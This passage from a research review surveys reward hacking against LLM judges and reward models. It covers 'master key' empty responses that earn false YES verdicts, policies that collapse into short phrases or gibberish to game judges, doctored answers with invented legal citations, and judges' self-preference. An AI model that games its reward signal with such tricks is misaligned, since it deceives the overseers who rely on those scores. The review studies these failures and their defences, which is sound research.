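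The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8B judge on reasoning that averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens per verdict. Policies trained with the 43-token judge showed more severe reward hacking than those trained with the 200-token judge, and policies trained with the 982-token judge had the highest gold scores on average. However, a higher gold score could mean better answers or a closer imitation of the gold judge's mistakes.

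### When the gold standard is also a language model

Like Gao and colleagues' experiment, both studies measure quality with a language model, so they miss any error that the training judge and the gold judge share. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem only by reading the outputs. Raychev and colleagues found a milder warning sign. In the run with a 4B policy and a 4B verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line. The gold judge compares two stories at a time, so it cannot penalise a policy for using nearly the same opening in many stories.

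Their gold judge, a Qwen3 model, also gave only a verdict, like the judges that did better in the comparison. Raychev and colleagues suggest that such judges may fall back on shared preferences when judging unfamiliar stories. If so, part of the verdict-only judges' advantage would come from their resemblance to the gold judge.

As a check, Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, compared 80 pairs of peak stories. It preferred the story from verdict-only training in 42 pairs, which is close to an even split. It chose that story in a minority of pairs with 4B judges (17 of 40) and a majority with 14B judges (25 of 40). Qwen3-235B belongs to the same family as the first judge, and no people rated the stories. A version of the paper also failed peer review at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

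In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to make the gold standard more reliable by using three frontier models from different companies. Their policies answered medical and science questions, and the training judge marked which criteria on a list each answer met. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share of the judge's newly credited criteria all three gold models rejected.

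With GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o-mini's size, so this compares judge quality rather than parameter counts.

The tests that Mahmoud and colleagues used to choose their judges give better evidence about the effect of size. The 20B and 120B versions of gpt-oss agreed with the gold models on about 90% and 92% of medical criteria, so a sixfold difference in size made little difference to agreement. A 30B Qwen3 model, though larger than the 20B gpt-oss, agreed on only 62% and passed far more criteria than it should have.

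They also varied the policy's size. With the weak judge and medical questions, the share of new credits rejected began at about 39% for the 7B, 14B and 32B policies and rose by about 25 percentage points. Larger policies did not exploit the judge more, which matches Gao and colleagues' result for scalar reward models and does not support the idea that larger policies hack sooner.

Even when three gold models agree, their judgment is limited by the list of criteria they apply. *Checking the Checkers* found that after training with the stronger judge, models that used the list preferred the trained policy, but models asked for an overall judgment preferred the original policy on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate and less concise.

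### A check against verified answers

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used school maths problems with known answers as the gold standard instead of a language model. The judge received only the problem and the proposed solution, and the reward came from how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the answer was correct. Policies with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters trained against judges from several families.

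Little in this set-up is a matter of taste. In one example, a 1.5B policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A 7B judge accepted the answer.

The table gives the results for the 0.5B policy, which solved 33% of test problems before this training. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start, then measured how often it accepted the policy's wrong solutions.

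| Judge | False positive rate at the start | False positive rate in steps 101–150 | Test problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

In all three families, the larger judge ended with a lower false positive rate, and the policy trained with it kept more of its ability. This supports the judge-size result from the other studies without relying on another model's judgments, although the Llama and OLMo judges differed in release as well as size. Family mattered about as much as size. For example, the 7B OLMo judge ended up accepting 89% of wrong solutions, slightly more than the 3B Qwen judge.

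None of these judges detectably improved the policy's accuracy on the test problems. For the 0.5B policy, the training recipe may be the reason, because training on verified answers brought no clear gain either. The 1.5B policy improved by 5.4 percentage points when trained on verified answers, so its lack of progress with the judges is more likely due to their errors.

Wang also examined whether a judge's lead over the policy matters more than the judge's own ability. To compare judges that started with different false positive rates, Wang divided the rise in each judge's rate by the distance from its starting rate to 100%. A judge whose rate rises from 16% to 47% has covered 37% of that distance.

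A 3B judge training a 0.5B policy reached the halfway mark after about 26 steps, while a 7B judge training a 1.5B policy took about 90. The 3B judge was about six times the size of its policy and the 7B judge about five times, so if relative size were decisive, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long. Wang had chosen this comparison in advance, but 12 combinations of judge and policy were too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

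The effect of policy size was inconsistent. Under the 7B judge, the larger policy reached the halfway mark sooner, but the two policies reached the 30% mark at nearly the same time. Under the 3B judge, the larger policy reached the 30% mark later. These results can't confirm or refute the pattern in Raychev and colleagues' experiment, where the 8B model declined early, because both of Wang's policies were far smaller than 8B and Wang's judges did not reason.

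Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the manuscript for *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* under the direction of Wang, its only human author. Each combination of judge and policy size had only two to four training runs. The drop in false positives as judge size increases is large enough to stand out even with so few runs, but the differences between policy sizes are too small to do so.

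## False rewards for empty and doctored answers

The judges in Wang's maths experiment had no correct answer to check against. Many training set-ups give the judge a reference answer, so it only has to decide whether the policy's answer matches. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) began the study in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after a training run of this kind went wrong. They were training a 7B Qwen2.5 policy on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge. The judge read the question, the policy's response and the reference answer, then answered YES (a reward of 1) or NO (a reward of 0).

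Partway through the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It replied to 94% of them with only the same short phrase, of the kind that introduces a worked solution, and to nearly all the rest with similar phrases. The 72B judge marked about 90% of these replies as correct.

A policy would end up there because empty replies can earn more reward than real attempts. Suppose the judge accepts half of the policy's real attempts. An empty reply that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns 0.4 more on average, so training makes empty replies more likely. The policy can also find them easily, because many real solutions open with such a phrase and it only needs to stop early. If the judge accepted empty replies 10% of the time, they would usually earn less than real attempts and training would discourage them,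 though they could still earn more on questions that the policy never gets right.

*Checking the Checkers* summarises a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues that fits this account. They planted false rewards in arithmetic tasks and found that the damage depended on the extra reward a trigger brought multiplied by how often the policy produced that trigger at the start. A false reward for one word cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

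### A test in which every YES is a mistake

To find out how common the problem was, Zhao and colleagues wrote ten responses with no content, which they call "master keys". Four are a punctuation mark or a blank space, and six are phrases that announce a solution without giving any of it. Each judge had to compare them with the reference answers to 18,252 questions from five test sets. Two cover general subjects (Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning), and the others cover school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder school maths (MATH) and competition maths (AIME). The prompt for general-purpose judges told them to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

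None of the ten responses contains an answer, so every YES is a false positive, and confirming this doesn't require a better judge. This avoids a weakness of the training studies with generative judges, where the gold standard was often another language model that the policy might also have fooled.

### The Qwen2.5 series from 0.5B to 72B

Zhao and colleagues ran the test on seven sizes of Qwen2.5. The false positive rate was lowest for the 0.5B judge and rose sharply at 1.5B and 3B. It was low again at 7B and 14B, then climbed at 32B and 72B. Averaged over the ten responses and five test sets, the 7B judge accepted 12.6% of the empty responses and the 72B judge accepted 66.8%. The pattern was similar on every test set.

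The 0.5B judge's low rate is no virtue, because a judge that answered NO to everything would have a false positive rate of zero. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues had every judge mark 2,500 real answers and compared the verdicts with GPT-4o's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the share of verdicts on which the two judges agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The 0.5B judge scored 0.10. It also scored 0.10 against human graders on a subset of 500 answers, so it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

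All the larger Qwen2.5 judges had a kappa between 0.81 and 0.92, including those that accepted many empty responses. The 14B judge had the highest kappa in the series (0.92), and the 72B judge had 0.89. A developer who compared the two only on real answers would see almost no difference, because real answers are rarely blank. The difference in how they treat blank answers matters once a policy can write anything that earns a reward.

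The fall in false positives between 1.5B and 7B agrees with Wang's results on wrong maths solutions, where the larger Qwen2.5 judges were also harder to fool. Wang tested no judge above 8B, so that experiment could not have detected a rise at 32B and 72B.

LLaMA3 judges did badly at both sizes that Zhao and colleagues tested. The 8B model accepted 76.9% of the empty responses and the 70B model 80.6%. On NaturalReasoning, the 8B model did worse, at 83.0% against 76.6%. Two sizes are too few to tell whether LLaMA3's acceptance rate dips at middle sizes, as Qwen2.5's does. A size of 7B or 8B does not by itself make a judge safe, since the LLaMA3 8B judge accepted six times as many empty responses as the Qwen2.5 7B judge.

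The proprietary judges had lower averages, at 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Rates varied widely by subject. Claude accepted 0.7% of the empty responses on Multi-subject RLVR but 28.2% on competition maths, while GPT-4o accepted 21.5% on school arithmetic and 3.6% on competition maths. The highest rate for a single response on one test set was 57.7% with Claude, 53.6% with GPT-4o and 37.3% with o1. The developers have not published the sizes of these models, so the results cannot be placed on the size curve.

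These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may do better or worse. *Checking the Checkers*, which covers research up to September 2026, repeats the original rates but reports no retest of the ten responses on judges released in 2026.

### Do large judges solve the question themselves?

Zhao and colleagues tentatively suggest that the curve arises because judges of different sizes compare answers in different ways. The 0.5B judge may only compare strings of characters, so it outputs NO whenever the response looks different from the reference. The 1.5B and 3B judges may detect loose similarities, such as shared symbols or units, but be unable to check them carefully, so they output YES too often. The 7B and 14B judges may be able to compare the response and reference properly.

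They suggest that the 32B and 72B judges solve the question themselves, compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the policy's response, and answer YES because the two match. The idea came from seeing Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes ignore its instructions and do this.

If this is the cause, a judge that isn't given the question should stop making the mistake. To test this, Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. In a separate test, they restored the question, asked the judge to reason step by step before its verdict, and took the majority of five verdicts. The table gives the false positive rates for two sizes of Qwen2.5, with averages across the five test sets in the bottom row.

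| Test set | 7B, standard | 7B, no question | 7B, reasoning and vote | 72B, standard | 72B, no question | 72B, reasoning and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 9.0% | 0.2% | 34.6% | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| NaturalReasoning | 15.2% | 2.3% | 23.9% | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 12.8% | 0.7% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| MATH (harder school maths) | 22.1% | 6.1% | 51.6% | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% |
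| AIME (competition maths) | 3.9% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Average | 12.6% | 1.9% | 40.4% | 66.8% | 11.6% | 50.9% |

Removing the question cut the 72B judge's false-reward rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. It also removed nearly all of the difference between the two judge sizes on four of the five test sets. This supports the idea that seeing the question somehow causes the large judge to make these errors.

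The NaturalReasoning results fit less well with the idea that the judge solves the question itself. The 72B judge still accepted half of the empty responses there without seeing the question, so it could not have been solving it. The 7B judge's rates also fell steeply, even though its errors were thought to have a different cause. Removing the question also simplifies the prompt, and a blank response may be easier to notice when only the reference answer is beside it. The test therefore shows that including the question affects the judges' rates, but it does not establish that the judge was solving it.

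The results with reasoning are in some ways better evidence for the hypothesis, because reasoning lets a judge write out a solution, which it can't do in a one-word answer. With reasoning and voting, the 7B judge's false positive rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on school arithmetic but barely moved on competition maths. For both sizes, the rate now falls as the maths gets harder. A judge that answers YES whenever its own solution matches the reference would show this pattern, because it solves easy problems more often.

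But self-solving can't fully explain LLaMA3's results. When the 8B LLaMA3 judge answered in one word, it accepted 82.0% of the empty responses on competition maths, and a model of that size is unlikely to have solved most of those problems without writing out any steps. It may simply be biased towards answering YES. Zhao and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

Reasoning and voting also narrowed the gap between sizes in Qwen2.5 but widened it in LLaMA3. They lowered the 72B Qwen2.5 judge's average rate of false rewards from 66.8% to 50.9% and raised the 7B judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%, so the gap shrank from 54 percentage points to about 10. With LLaMA3, the published rates imply that the 8B judge's average fell from 76.9% to about 42% and the 70B judge's from 80.6% to about 69%, so the gap grew from about 4 points to about 28. The larger judge was worse in both families under both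 methods, but how much worse depended heavily on how Zhao and colleagues asked for the verdict. They added reasoning and voting together, so the results don't separate the two effects. The judges were general-purpose models given a new prompt, unlike the reasoning judges that researchers trained specifically to supply rewards.

### A second test with a different result

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested some of the same models at about the same time and found a much lower false positive rate for the 72B judge. It used 471 maths problems and 13 kinds of bogus response, including empty symbols, gibberish and instructions aimed at the judge. With empty symbols, the false positive rates for Qwen2.5 were 3.4% at 1.5B, 8.3% at 7B, 0.9% at 14B, 2.1% at 32B and 0.4% at 72B. In Zhao and colleagues' standard test, the 72B judge's average false positive rates on the three maths sets were between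 54% and 88%.

The gap may come from whether the prompt included the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* describes including the question as an improvement for judges trained to check answers, which suggests that the general-purpose judges may have seen only the response and the reference. If so, the two studies would agree, because the 72B judge's average was also between 0% and 2.8% on maths when Zhao and colleagues left the question out. However, *From Accuracy to Robustness* also describes pairing every bogus response with its original problem, so this explanation is only a guess.

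*From Accuracy to Robustness* also tested two related series. Among Qwen2.5 models specialised in maths, the false-reward rate for empty symbols fell from 44.4% at 1.5B to 29.7% at 7B and 18.9% at 72B. Among Qwen models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, the rate was 23.6% at 1.5B, 22.7% at 7B, 4.5% at 14B and 7.0% at 32B. Larger judges were mostly safer in the paper's tests, but there were exceptions. For example, the 32B general-purpose Qwen2.5 judge accepted 16.6% of one kind of response that the 14B and 72B judges never accepted.

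The two studies agree that judges below 7B are not reliably safe and that a 14B Qwen2.5 judge rarely rewards empty responses, but they disagree about larger judges. The rise in false rewards at 32B and 72B comes from one model family under one kind of prompt, so it doesn't show that large judges in general are prone to false rewards. It does show that a developer can't make a judge safe just by choosing a bigger one.

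### Teaching a judge to reject empty answers

Zhao and colleagues repaired their judges by adding examples of empty answers to the training data. The original data had 160,000 answers collected by other researchers, each labelled YES or NO. For the new examples, they had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions, then kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it NO, because a first sentence usually restates the task without solving any of it. The added examples included none of the ten test responses.

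After one pass of training on the combined data, a 7B Qwen2.5 judge was at least as robust to empty responses as a 32B judge. The 7B judge accepted an average of 0.1% of them, and the 32B judge accepted 0.8%. The highest acceptance rate for any single response on one test set was 2.9% for the 7B judge and 5.4% for the 32B judge. Their agreement with GPT-4o on real answers was 0.91 and 0.89, respectively, so they were not simply rejecting everything.

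Most of the drop came from ordinary training in judging, together with a change of prompt, rather than from the 20,000 added examples. An existing 7B judge, which was trained from the same base model on only the original 160,000 examples and used a different prompt, already had an average rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. The added examples helped most in the worst case, where they cut the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. There was no such comparison for the 32B judge.

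Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted two-thirds of the empty responses, also labelled the original 160,000 answers. The 7B judge mostly did not inherit this weakness, presumably because most of the labelled answers were real attempts. A large judge can label normal answers well enough to train a smaller one, even if it would be a dangerous source of reward for a policy that can write anything.

Training a judge to be more accurate can also make it easier to fool. *From Accuracy to Robustness* trained a 1.5B judge on labelled answers, which raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, but also raised its false positive rate on responses that open with a misleading claim from 21.7% to 35.0%. When the trained judge was used to train a policy, its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's after about 450 steps, and the policy had learned to write single symbols or long stretches of gibberish.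 The original judge caused no visible hacking, although it was also easy to fool in the fixed test. The researchers suspect that their policy was not strong enough to find the original judge's weaknesses.

They had better results with xVerify, a family of judges that other researchers had trained to give a verdict without written reasoning. Its 0.5B and 3B versions accepted 0.2% of the empty symbols, so a very small judge can resist these responses after suitable training. However, the 0.5B version was less accurate on ordinary answers, recognising an average of only 62% of correct ones, compared with 78% for the 3B version. The researchers also trained a policy with the 3B judge, and the judge's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training.

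*Checking the Checkers* points out that Zhao and colleagues never trained a policy against their repaired judges. A policy might find a weakness that none of their ten responses revealed. When Zhao and colleagues searched a large collection of sentences for phrases similar in meaning to their own, they quickly found new ones that fooled GPT-4o, including one it accepted as an answer to half of the school arithmetic questions. Blocking a fixed list of phrases would therefore not be enough.

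*Checking the Checkers* also reports a repair that Li, Wu and Liu did test during training. They searched for short strings that fooled their judge and trained the judge to reject them. Without this repair, five of their ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Across two sets of questions, the repair prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But when they repeated the search on the repaired judges, they found new strings with false positive rates between 8.75% and 31%. They tried only one combination of policy and judge, so this result doesn't show whether size matters.

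### Doctored answers and scalar reward models

Besides blank responses, a policy can earn false rewards with answers that look good but contain a serious mistake. To test this, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of good and flawed answers covering 13 kinds of flaw. Unlike the judges above, the eight models they tested are scalar reward models and see no reference answer. Each model is measured by how often it scores the good answer higher, so guessing would give 50%.

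About two-thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. Two New York lawyers wrote or revised the questions and the good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs. In one example, a tenant whose home has mould and unreliable heating asks how to fight an eviction. The doctored answer gives similar advice but cites unsupported legal authority, including a case that appears to be invented. The doctored answers average only 1% longer than the good ones, so a model's preference for length cannot explain many of its mistakes. The remaining pairs come from an existing instruction-following test and did not go through this process.

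The table gives the results on the 967 pairs that Liu and colleagues set aside for testing.

| Reward model | Base model | Size | Good answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5% |
| InternLM2-reward | InternLM2 | 1.8B | 70.0% |
| GRM | Llama 3.2 | 3B | 74.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Llama 3.2 | 3B | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | Mistral | 7B | 71.0% |
| FsfairX | Llama 3 | 8B | 71.8% |
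| Skywork-Reward | Llama 3.1 | 8B | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-reward | InternLM2 | 20B | 79.9% |

The smallest model did worst, but the largest came third, behind a 3B and an 8B model. Liu and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not solve the problem.

The eight models can't show how much size matters, because they differ in many other ways. The two 3B models both started from Llama 3.2, yet one scored almost nine points higher than the other. The two 8B models, built on successive versions of Llama 3, were more than 12 points apart. These differences must come largely from training data and methods, and they are about as large as the ten-point difference between the 1.8B and 20B InternLM2 models.

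The two InternLM2 models offer the closest comparison of sizes because both started from the same base series, whereas the three Skywork models, which also differ in size, each started from a different base model. The 20B InternLM2 model did better overall than the 1.8B model. It preferred the good answer in 91% of pairs where the doctored one adjusted its reasoning to suit the user, compared with 51% for the 1.8B model. But the 1.8B model was better at rejecting answers padded with irrelevant citations, doing so in 96% of pairs, compared with 79% for the 20B model.

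The 20B model's third place also depends on the mix of flaws in the test. It did poorly on 226 pairs in which the worse response answers a different question or follows a different instruction from the one given. On the other 741 pairs, the published rates imply that it preferred the good answer 84% of the time, compared with 83% for the 3B Skywork model and 82% for the 8B one, which would put it narrowly first.

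Every model had at least one serious weakness. The 3B GRM model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time when the doctored answer dropped legal caveats and presented likely outcomes as certain. The 0.6B Skywork model preferred the good answer 34% of the time when the doctored answer cited invented sources. Training a policy against either model would reward the policy for the corresponding flaw, but Liu and colleagues did not train any policies to test whether they would learn it.

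They did find a way to reduce these weaknesses without retraining. A scalar reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, h, and calculates the score as w·h, where w is a fixed list of weights. Liu and colleagues took the training pairs that fooled a model and averaged the difference between h for the doctored answer and h for the good one. This gives a direction v, scaled to length 1, along which a flaw raises the score. They then changed the weights to

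w − α(w·v)v.

With α = 1, moving an answer along v no longer changes its score. Larger values of α turn the reward for the flaw into a penalty. In practice, the researchers removed several directions at once and chose α separately for each model.

For each model, they targeted the three or four kinds of legal flaw it had handled worst in the training pairs. On new pairs with those flaws, the models preferred the good answer more often, by an average of 21 percentage points. The smallest model (0.6B) went from 53% to 86% and the largest (20B) from 73% to 88%. The gap between them shrank from 20 points to three, though the two models' figures cover partly different flaws. Much of the small model's weakness on these flaws therefore came from how it weighted information it had already extracted from the answers, which a developer can correct without making the model larger.

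## Whether smaller judges favour their own answers more

Two studies from 2025 measured how self-preference changes with judge size, accounting for the fact that larger models usually write better answers, and their results seem to conflict. One found that self-preference almost disappears in larger judges, while the other found that larger judges are more likely to choose their own answer when it is wrong.

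### Subtracting a gold judgment

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare a judge's verdicts with independent verdicts on the same answers. Let q be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, and let b be the judge's bias towards itself. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge picks its own answer with probability σ(q + b), while an unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(q). The gold-adjusted self-preference score, which they call the DBG score, is the average difference over all questions:

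average of [σ(q + b) − σ(q)]

Nobody can observe q or b directly, so the score is the share of questions on which the judge picks its own answer minus the share on which a gold panel picks that answer. This is close to Roytburg and colleagues' definition. A positive score means the judge favours its own answers.

The panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which come from different model families than the main judges under test. To check the panel, people compared answers from the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 to 100 instructions. They preferred the 70B model's answer in 63% of cases and the panel preferred it in 66%, but people and the panel agreed on only 74% of the pairs. The panel is therefore more reliable for overall win rates than for single verdicts.

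Chen, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 judges above 7B showed much less self-preference than those of 7B or below. The judges, which ranged from 0.5B to 72B, compared their own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B on 500 open-ended instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. Self-preference was 41.7 percentage points for the 0.5B judge and 2.1 for the 14B judge. Calculated from the published win rates, it was 2.6 points for the 32B judge and −2.2 for the 72B judge, which slightly undervalued its own answers.

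The differences among the three largest judges are too small to interpret. With 500 questions, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance, and the choice of gold judges can change a score by about as much. For example, in a comparison between the base versions of Llama 3.1, the 8B judge scored 21.6 points and the 70B judge 0.4, but leaving DeepSeek-V3 out of the panel of gold judges changed the scores to 18.7 and 3.3.

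Much of the 0.5B judge's score may reflect guessing rather than favouritism. Its rival was 140 times larger, so the judge's own answers presumably lost most comparisons. If the panel preferred them in 8 of 100 comparisons, a judge choosing at random would still pick them 50 times. Its score would be the difference, 42 points, which is almost exactly the published figure. Guessing is plausible because Zhao and colleagues found that the 0.5B Qwen2.5 judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

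The comparison of pre-trained with post-trained models has the same weakness. Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.6 points after pre-training alone and 0.2 after post-training. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that self-preference already exists before post-training, and that post-training does not necessarily make it worse. However, their figures imply that the pre-trained model picked its own answer about 44% of the time, while the panel picked it about 18% of the time. The model's rate is again close to guessing, and the researchers had to put two worked examples in the prompt to get any verdicts from the pre-trained models.

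Style seems to explain part of the gap between sizes. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in a more attractive style, the pre-trained 8B Llama judge's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and the 70B judge's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. The rewriting may have removed stylistic cues that led each judge to prefer its own answer. It may also have improved the weaker model's answers, and a judge that guesses gets a lower score when its own answers lose less often.

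Training data also affects self-preference. After the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same set of about 200,000 conversations, the two models scored 2.1 and 1.1 points. The official post-trained versions, which were trained on different data, scored 6.1 and 7.6. Part of the self-preference in a size series may therefore depend on how much the judges' training differed from their rival's.

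### Justified and harmful self-preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, needed no gold judges because they used questions whose answers a program can check: 500 maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts (MMLU) and a set of programming tasks (MBPP+). Their 11 judges were five Qwen2.5 models from 3B to 72B, four Llama 3 models from 3B to 70B, and the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2.

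Every judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from a 1B Llama model to GPT-4o. Using the same models makes the judges comparable, because a judge that faced only weak models could justifiably choose its own answers more often. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

The most informative pairs are those in which exactly one answer is right. If the judge picks its own answer and that answer is right, its self-preference is justified, or "legitimate" in the paper's terms. If it picks its own answer although only the rival's is right, its self-preference is harmful. Chen, Wei and colleagues turn this into two measures:

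- The justified share is the share of the judge's choices of its own answer in which that answer was right.
- The harmful rate covers only pairs in which the judge was wrong and the rival right. It is the share of these in which the judge still chose itself.

Both generally rose with size in the Qwen2.5 series, though not at every step:

| Qwen2.5 judge | Facts: justified share | Facts: harmful rate | Maths: justified share | Maths: harmful rate | Code: justified share | Code: harmful rate |
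|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 41.2% | 53.7% | 84.0% | 57.5% | 49.1% | 46.6% |
| 7B | 69.4% | 63.6% | 93.5% | 56.9% | 77.2% | 47.7% |
| 14B | 77.2% | 68.4% | 95.2% | 59.5% | 78.3% | 53.6% |
| 32B | 79.8% | 76.0% | 97.7% | 71.0% | 89.6% | 50.2% |
| 72B | 84.1% | 73.5% | 97.3% | 86.2% | 85.1% | 62.7% |

The larger judges were also more accurate. On factual questions where only one of the two answers was right, the 3B judge chose the right one 47% of the time and the 72B judge 78%. Across all 11 judges, a model's accuracy in answering questions correlated strongly with its accuracy in judging answers to them (between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the task).

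The harmful rate rises less consistently with model size in the other families. On maths, the rate was 33% for the 3B Llama judge, 30% for the 8B judge, and 39% and 34% for two 70B judges. On facts, it rose from 30% for the 3B judge to 73% for the newer 70B judge, but was only 52% for the older 70B judge. The two Gemma judges' rates were within about two points of each other on facts and code, but the larger judge's rate was seven points higher on maths.

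Even within Qwen2.5, the harmful rate varied widely between rivals, which the averages don't show. On maths, the 72B judge's harmful rate was 100% against five of the seven rivals, but 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. A weak rival seldom solves a problem that the 72B model gets wrong, so the rate against it is based on few cases, yet it counts as much in the average as the rate against GPT-4o. Against GPT-4o, the harmful rate on facts was 59% for the 3B judge and 21% for the 72B judge, the opposite of the overall trend.

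The published tables also can't all come from the same set of verdicts. On maths against the rival Phi-3.5, the 72B judge has a justified share of 100%, meaning it never chose a wrong answer of its own over a right one, but it also has a harmful rate of 100%, meaning it always did. The harmful rates probably come from verdicts in which the judge couldn't declare a tie. With ties allowed, the 3B judge chose its own answer in fewer than 2% of maths comparisons, far too few to fit its harmful rate of 57.5%.

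If the harmful rates exclude ties, a judge choosing at random would have a rate of 50%. The 3B Qwen judge's rate was always within eight percentage points of that, so its lower rate is not evidence of fairness. The higher rates of the larger judges show that they consistently chose their own wrong answers, but not that they did so because the answers were theirs. A model that treats a false claim as true may prefer any answer that repeats it. Roytburg and colleagues controlled for this, but Chen, Wei and colleagues did not.

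### Why the two results can both be right

The harmful rate leaves out how often a judge is wrong in the first place. To get the share of all comparisons that end in harmful self-preference, one has to multiply:

harmful cases = share of errors × self-preference given an error

Suppose a small judge's answer is wrong and its rival's is right in 40% of comparisons, and the judge chooses its own answer in half of those. Harmful self-preference then affects 20% of its comparisons. If a large judge is wrong and its rival right in 10% of comparisons, and it chooses its own answer in 80% of those, the share is 8%. The large judge shows harmful self-preference in fewer comparisons overall, even though it is more likely to choose its own answer when that answer is wrong and the rival's is right.

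The gold-adjusted score averages over all comparisons, so it can fall as judges get larger even while the harmful rate rises. It also subtracts the wins that a judge deserved but didn't give itself, so it differs from the 20% and 8% in this example. The studies also used different tasks, and an open-ended question often has no answer that is simply wrong.

The overall share matters more for a benchmark, and the larger Qwen2.5 judges did better on it. When the 3B judge chose its own answer on factual questions, it was wrong 59% of the time, compared with 16% for the 72B judge. The harmful rate matters more when a model serves as the judge in its own training. A judge that reliably approves the policy's mistakes would reinforce them more than one that guesses, which would reward them only half the time.

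### Reasoning before the verdict

In the results so far, the judges tested by Chen, Wei and colleagues answered with a single letter. The researchers also let some judges write a short explanation first. They then tested Llama and Qwen models of matching sizes that had been trained to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The harmful rate fell with short reasoning and usually fell further with long reasoning.

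| Judge | Maths: none | Maths: short | Maths: long | Facts: none | Facts: short | Facts: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% | 63.6% | 40.4% | 33.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% | 68.4% | 63.3% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% | 76.0% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| Llama 8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% | 48.1% | 41.2% | 40.2% |
| Llama 70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% | 73.4% | 68.5% | 61.9% |

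The results for short reasoning are easier to interpret because the same model judged with and without it. The judges with long reasoning are different models that wrote their own answers and made different mistakes, so the length of the reasoning was not the only difference.

With reasoning, the effect of size persisted on maths and facts but reversed on code. With long reasoning, the 32B Qwen judge still had about twice the harmful rate of the 7B judge on maths. On code, the rate fell from 15.7% at 7B to 12.9% at 14B and 5.4% at 32B. The larger model may have been better at using reasoning to work out whether a program runs correctly.

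The benefit of reasoning is less clear on open-ended instructions, which have no single correct answer to check against. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three models built on the same 32B Qwen2.5 model. The ordinary version had a gold-adjusted score of 2.6 points, while two versions trained to reason scored 4.8 and 0.6.

### Do judges favour text they find probable?

Judges usually aren't told which answer is theirs, so something in the text must lead them to it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that judges favour text they find probable and that a model's own answers tend to be the most probable to it. They measure this with perplexity:

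perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

If a model gives every token in an answer a probability of one in four, the answer's perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means the model gives the tokens higher probabilities on average.

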